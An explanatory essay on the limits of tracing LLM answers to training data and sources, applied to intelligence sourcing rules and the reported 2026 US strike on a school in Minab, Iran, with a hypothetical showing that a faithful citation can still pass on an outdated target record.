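A match between an answer and a training document does not show that the document caused the answer. A sentence about a famous building may appear on thousands of pages, and the tool shows ten of them. The model may have learned the fact from a page with different wording, or put together a common phrase without learning it from any particular document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the answer or citations for it.

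The absence of a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the matching text. The tool did well at finding the true source of pieces of seven tokens, but it fell far behind another method on pieces longer than 15 tokens.

The tool is still useful for investigating where information came from. In the earlier example of an evacuation procedure that the Army had dropped, an investigator could search for a distinctive sentence from the old manual to check whether the manual was in the training data.

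### Estimating which training documents mattered

The direct way to find out whether a document influenced an answer is to train the model again without it. Doing this for each of 3.2 billion documents is impossible. *Influence functions* estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence = ∇L(query)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient, ∇L, gives how much and in which direction the loss changes as each weight changes. If the answer and a document pull the weights in the same direction, the influence is high. H, the Hessian (not the hash function above), describes how strongly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place.

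For example, suppose a model has only one weight and learns the average of 100 numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. With a loss of half the squared error, H is 1. For a query whose correct answer is 6, the two gradients are 5 − 6 = −1 and 5 − 14 = −9, and their product is 9. Dividing by 100 gives a predicted increase of 0.09 in the loss on the query if the 14 is removed. Recomputing the average without the 14 gives 4.91, and the loss actually increases by about 0.095.

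This is much harder for a language model. For one with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used one for a model of that size and 365 million training passages. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, or about 24 trillion for the whole collection. They had to compute these only once and could reuse them for every question.

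They found that the passages that best stated a fact were often not the ones that most influenced the model's answer. A simple keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that made the answer more likely after one extra training step. Some of those passages only reinforced a name or a type of answer. The difference between support and use therefore applies to training data as well as to retrieved passages, although it was smaller in larger models.

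Recent tests show that the estimates can be unreliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For the facts that only the model trained on the full collection had learned, they checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. At best, 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. Many of the others mentioned only one, such as Paris without France.

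The other 65 percent aren't necessarily errors, because a sentence about Paris may make "Paris" a more likely answer. But an investigator looking for the page where the model learned a fact would have to read many sentences that don't state it. There may also be no such page. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the model's accuracy on one set of facts only from 18.8 to 15.1 percent, so it apparently didn't need those sentences for many of the facts it got right.

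A fact is harder to trace to its sources in the training data when many documents state it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which training documents contained each one. A standard method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when each appeared in 50. A fact like the height of the Eiffel Tower probably appears in far more than 50 documents.

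Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the usual formula treats the few words in a document that state the fact. Once the model has learned a fact, it predicts those words confidently, and the formula multiplies their contribution by 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability. At a probability of 0.99, only 1 percent of the signal remains. The formula then averages that signal with the signals from all the other words. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, though the test used invented facts that the researchers had added to an already trained model of 4 billion weights.

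The computing time required is a further obstacle. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, on models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. OLMo's training data is about 800 times larger. Another project, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), used about 5,700 GPU-hours just to check its estimates by retraining. Such checks matter because, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes, several studies have found that the estimates correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers change the training data.

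Usually only the developer of a commercial model could attempt any of this, because the calculation requires both the weights and the training data. An outside auditor would have to accept the developer's results or negotiate access to both.

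## Intelligence sourcing rules and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon's traceability principle covers how developers build a system, but US intelligence agencies also have rules for sourcing individual statements. Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 apply to the reports that analysts write for policymakers and commanders, and they require much more than a chatbot's numbered link. A statement that follows such rules can still be disastrously wrong if its source is out of date. An outdated source reportedly led the US to strike an Iranian primary school in February 2026.

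### What an analyst has to cite

The rules came out of the September 11 attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to National Intelligence University, these failures led Congress to require, in a 2004 law, that someone evaluate how well intelligence reports handle evidence and uncertainty. The Director of National Intelligence issued both directives in 2007 and revised them in January 2015.

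The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* quotes the original Directive 206, which required sourcing for all significant information on which a report's judgments "depend". Worledge and colleagues call sources of this kind contributive. Suppose an analyst reaches a conclusion from an intercepted phone call but cites only a newspaper article that agrees with it. The article supports her conclusion, but she hasn't met the requirement, because the conclusion depends on the call.

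The 2015 version, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires sourcing information in every version of a covered report that an agency sends out, with a few exceptions. Analysts combine several forms of sourcing information, including source reference citations, which identify the document behind a statement, and source descriptors, which describe the quality of that source. They also use appended reference citations and summary statements about the sources as a group.

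Directive 203 lists what a descriptor can cover. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 203*, the factors include:

- how accurate and complete the information is
- how old it is, and whether it is still current
- what access and expertise the source had, and what motives or bias
- whether an adversary may have hidden or planted something
- technical details of how an agency collected it

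In its answer about the Eiffel Tower, a chatbot prints "[1]" and a link to the travel page. A descriptor might read, "Commercial travel page, last edited in 2021, with no measurements of its own." The reader would then know when the page was last edited without opening it.

Directive 203 also makes analysts responsible for the rigor of their work and describes the role of an Analytic Ombuds, an official who handles concerns about that rigor (summarized in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Objectivity*). A reviewer can therefore ask the analyst why she trusted a source. A company can take responsibility for deploying a chatbot, but nobody there chose passage 1 as the source for that sentence.

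An analyst's source descriptor contains specific claims about dates, access and collection, which a colleague with the underlying reports can check. This is true even though the descriptor is her own account of her sources, and even if she looked for them after making up her mind.

The rules now extend to AI tools. Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard covers how analysts cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services. According to Pangea Research, a private firm, the standard also covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool.

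These rules may not apply to a list of targets or to a record in a target database. According to pangearesearch's *Show Your Work*, each agency designates which of its products the sourcing directive covers, in consultation with the Director's office.

### The strike and its death toll

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Evidence points to a US Tomahawk, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show at least six precise strikes inside the base and another on the school (Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*).

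The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base. The New York Times (2026) found from the images that the watchtowers near the building had been removed, three public entrances had been opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink.

Reported death tolls differ:

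- In March, Iranian state media gave at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which carried a CNN report.
- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted on March 12.
- In May, Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, put the toll at over 170, mostly students.
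- On November 26, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gave 156 civilians, including 120 children.

The widest gap is in the number of children. The Pentagon has released no findings that could settle it.

### What went wrong, according to press reports

Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible. Six days later, The New York Times described how the mistake seemed to have happened. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had labeled the school building a military target in data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Central Command officers used that outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached the officers.

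A label like this can easily become outdated. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defense official said that specialized analysts designate a building years in advance, with layers of oversight, but that nobody necessarily reviews the designation again until commanders consider a strike.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the change at Minab in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Officials reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated its entry.

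The missing link was part of a larger problem. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

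In July, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab, which summarized CNN's report on July 8, got no reply from Central Command. In the March accounts, an old record had gone unnoticed. If CNN's sources are right, the officials had reason to think that some of the records were bad.

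Rechecking the entries would have taken time but was perhaps feasible. If one analyst needed two hours to compare an entry with new images, 1,000 entries would take 2,000 hours, or a working week for 50 people. The military may not have had 50 analysts available. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to apply AI to intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

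US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If so, old images alone would not explain the error. Even those images probably showed a separate building with its own entrances, and somebody either misread them or never looked.

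Most of these accounts trace back to a few reports by Reuters, The New York Times, CNN and the Los Angeles Times, so there are fewer independent sources than accounts. Human Rights Watch, for example, relayed the Times's reporting, and The New Arab relayed CNN's. The original reports relied heavily on unnamed officials, but their main points are still fairly credible because different newsrooms with different sources identified the same outdated record.

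### The investigation that the Pentagon has not released

President Trump said on June 24 that it may never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). By then, the Pentagon had moved the investigation to a higher level but had not acknowledged any preliminary findings.

On July 13, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the findings of the Pentagon's probe of the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Senator Tim Kaine sent a letter with more specific questions and asked for answers by August 14 (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). He wanted to know how analysts can formally report concerns about a target, what review follows, and why the school stayed on the target list for years when public data clearly showed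 it was a school.

In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would stay secret until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg. Advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had reportedly told staff not to expect a release before November 3, although the report had been nearly finished for months. On November 26, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. There is no sign that it had done so by December 5.

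The Pentagon also seems to have passed up one source of evidence, a full damage assessment by DIA. The military assesses the damage from a strike in three phases, and DIA almost always carries out the last and most thorough one. CNN's sources said, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that as of early July nobody had asked DIA to do this for Minab. DIA had been asked to join the initial, more superficial review, but it may not have accepted.

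### What part AI played

Nobody disputes that the US used AI in the campaign. Central Command relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets and weapons. By O'Connor's count, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Claude, Anthropic's language model, is one component of Maven (Defense One, 2026).

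Accounts of what Claude did there differ. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting targets, and attributes more to Maven and old data. Both could be true, since Claude might have ranked long lists of sites that analysts had all entered years earlier.

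Several accounts blame people for the school strike. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that human intelligence failures caused it, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Later details mostly fit that view. Analysts had created the entry by hand, a person's note had gone astray, and officials had reportedly bypassed the software's warnings. The US military has made terrible mistakes without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

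However, O'Connor writes that media reports also blame over-reliance on AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that operators have very little time to review each package of intelligence, so mistakes will follow. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

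To settle this, an investigator would have to know whether officers would have struck the school without the software. They quite possibly would have, since the database listed the building as part of a base that was an obvious target on the first day of a war. But a slower campaign might have left time to heed the warnings, though commanders chose the pace and Maven may only have made it feasible. No public evidence shows whether Maven or Claude recommended this building, or what an officer saw on the screen if one of them did.

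Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, puts less weight on who or what made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can speed up that kind of error. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results. If CNN's sources are right, the missing third phase of the damage assessment is an example.

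### The four questions at Minab

We can apply the four questions from the first section to the claim that the building was a military target, as far as press reports allow.

The DIA data labeled the building as a military target, so anyone who checked the claim against its source would have found that they agreed.

Central Command also appears to have used the source. The New York Times and CNN reported that officers created the coordinates from DIA's information. An investigator can confirm this from files and interviews, whereas confirming that a language model used a source would require experiments.

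The failure began with the source, whose label described the building as it was before 2016. An analyst had questioned the record in a tool that was not connected to it, and later reviews apparently carried the old label forward.

Outsiders still do not know which system and which people produced the decision, including which version of the database entry was used, what software handled it, what part Claude played, if any, and which officers approved the strike. The Pentagon may know all of this. One of CNN's sources said officials understood within days how the mistake had happened.

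### Hypothetical: a model recommends the site and cites the database

*This case is invented.* Suppose an officer asks a language model for targets near Minab. The software retrieves the database entry. The model writes, "The building is part of a Revolutionary Guard naval facility [1]," and recommends a strike.

An investigator who ran the tests from the earlier sections on that sentence would find nothing wrong:

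- An entailment check returns 1, because the entry implies the sentence.
- She changes the entry to read "primary school" and reruns the model, which drops the recommendation. The entry determined the answer.
- Without the entry, the model gives the sentence almost no probability, so it was not answering from memory.
- The written reasoning reads, "Entry 1 lists this as a naval facility, so it is a valid target." That is a true account of what the model did.
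- The hash in the log matches the stored entry, so nobody has tampered with it.

The citation is correct and faithful even though the target is a school, because these tests compare the answer only with the source or with the process that produced it. They don't check whether the source describes the building accurately.

A model that follows its sources more closely would only pass the error on more reliably. Public data showed that the building was a school, so a model might have learned this in training and flagged the entry as wrong, as Qwen2.5-14B did with some altered passages. An officer would want that warning. But telling a model to answer only from the supplied documents, a common way to reduce invented answers, may also make such a warning less likely.

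Checking a claim repeatedly doesn't help if every check goes back to the same record. Suppose 20 of 1,000 old entries are wrong. Three reviewers who only reread the entries will approve all 1,000, including the 20 errors. One reviewer who looks at new satellite images and catches 90 percent of the errors will leave 2. According to Kaine's letter, the school was "revalidated" as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. A reviewer would want to know what evidence the people who revalidated it looked at.

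A source descriptor like those Directive 203 describes might have helped in the hypothetical case. It could read, "Military label predates 2016; images about seven years old; an analyst questioned the label in 2019." Software could fill in the dates automatically, but it could add the analyst's doubt only if it had access to the tool where the analyst recorded it. The descriptor would also help only if someone acted on it, which is not safe to assume if commanders at Minab did bypass warnings about old intelligence.

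### The records a reviewer would need

For the real strike, as for the invented one, a reviewer would learn little from a better citation. She would need records of how the entry got into the database, who doubted it and what people did with it:

| Record | What a reviewer could learn from it | What press reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| The entry's age and full edit history | When the label was last true, and what each later reviewer looked at | Several reviews and no update |
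| The 2019 note, with a list of who could open it | Whether anyone responsible for the target could have seen it | The tool had no link to the target database |
| Queries made before the strike | Whether anybody checked other databases, new images or a public map | Little or nothing |
| Warnings shown, and the response to each | Who saw them, who bypassed them and for what stated reason | Three sources say officials ignored them for expediency |
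| Approvals | Who accepted the target, on which version of the entry, and after how long | No names or times |

If a model had been involved, she would also need the kind of log entry described in the previous section.

The approval record needs to show what was on the officer's screen and for how long, as well as who approved the target. A log that stores only "approved" would not distinguish an officer who approved one target after ten minutes with new images from an officer who approved 40 in the same time. With the screen record, a reviewer could at least identify approvals made too quickly for a careful check.

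Warnings deserve similar treatment. If the platform had required an officer to type a reason before dismissing an alert, the military would now have a written reason from before anyone knew that children had died. Instead, reporters have had to rely on what unnamed sources remembered months later. Officers might type something meaningless, but the entry would still show who dismissed which alert and when.

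The Pentagon is investigating its own strike and controls when, or whether, the public will read the result. If an inspector general or a congressional committee also held a copy of these records, the Pentagon could still delay its report, but other people could start examining the records without it.

Most of the 2026 bills on military AI would require logs from the weapon or the software that recommends targets. Such a log would help an investigator trace the queries, warnings and approvals, but it would not contain the 2019 note, because the analyst wrote it in a tool that the target database could not reach. To find the note, the investigator would have to search the other intelligence systems for the same building. Every target in DIA's database has its own identifier. If analysts had to attach that identifier to any note about the site, an investigator, or an officer before a strike,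 could find all the notes with one search.
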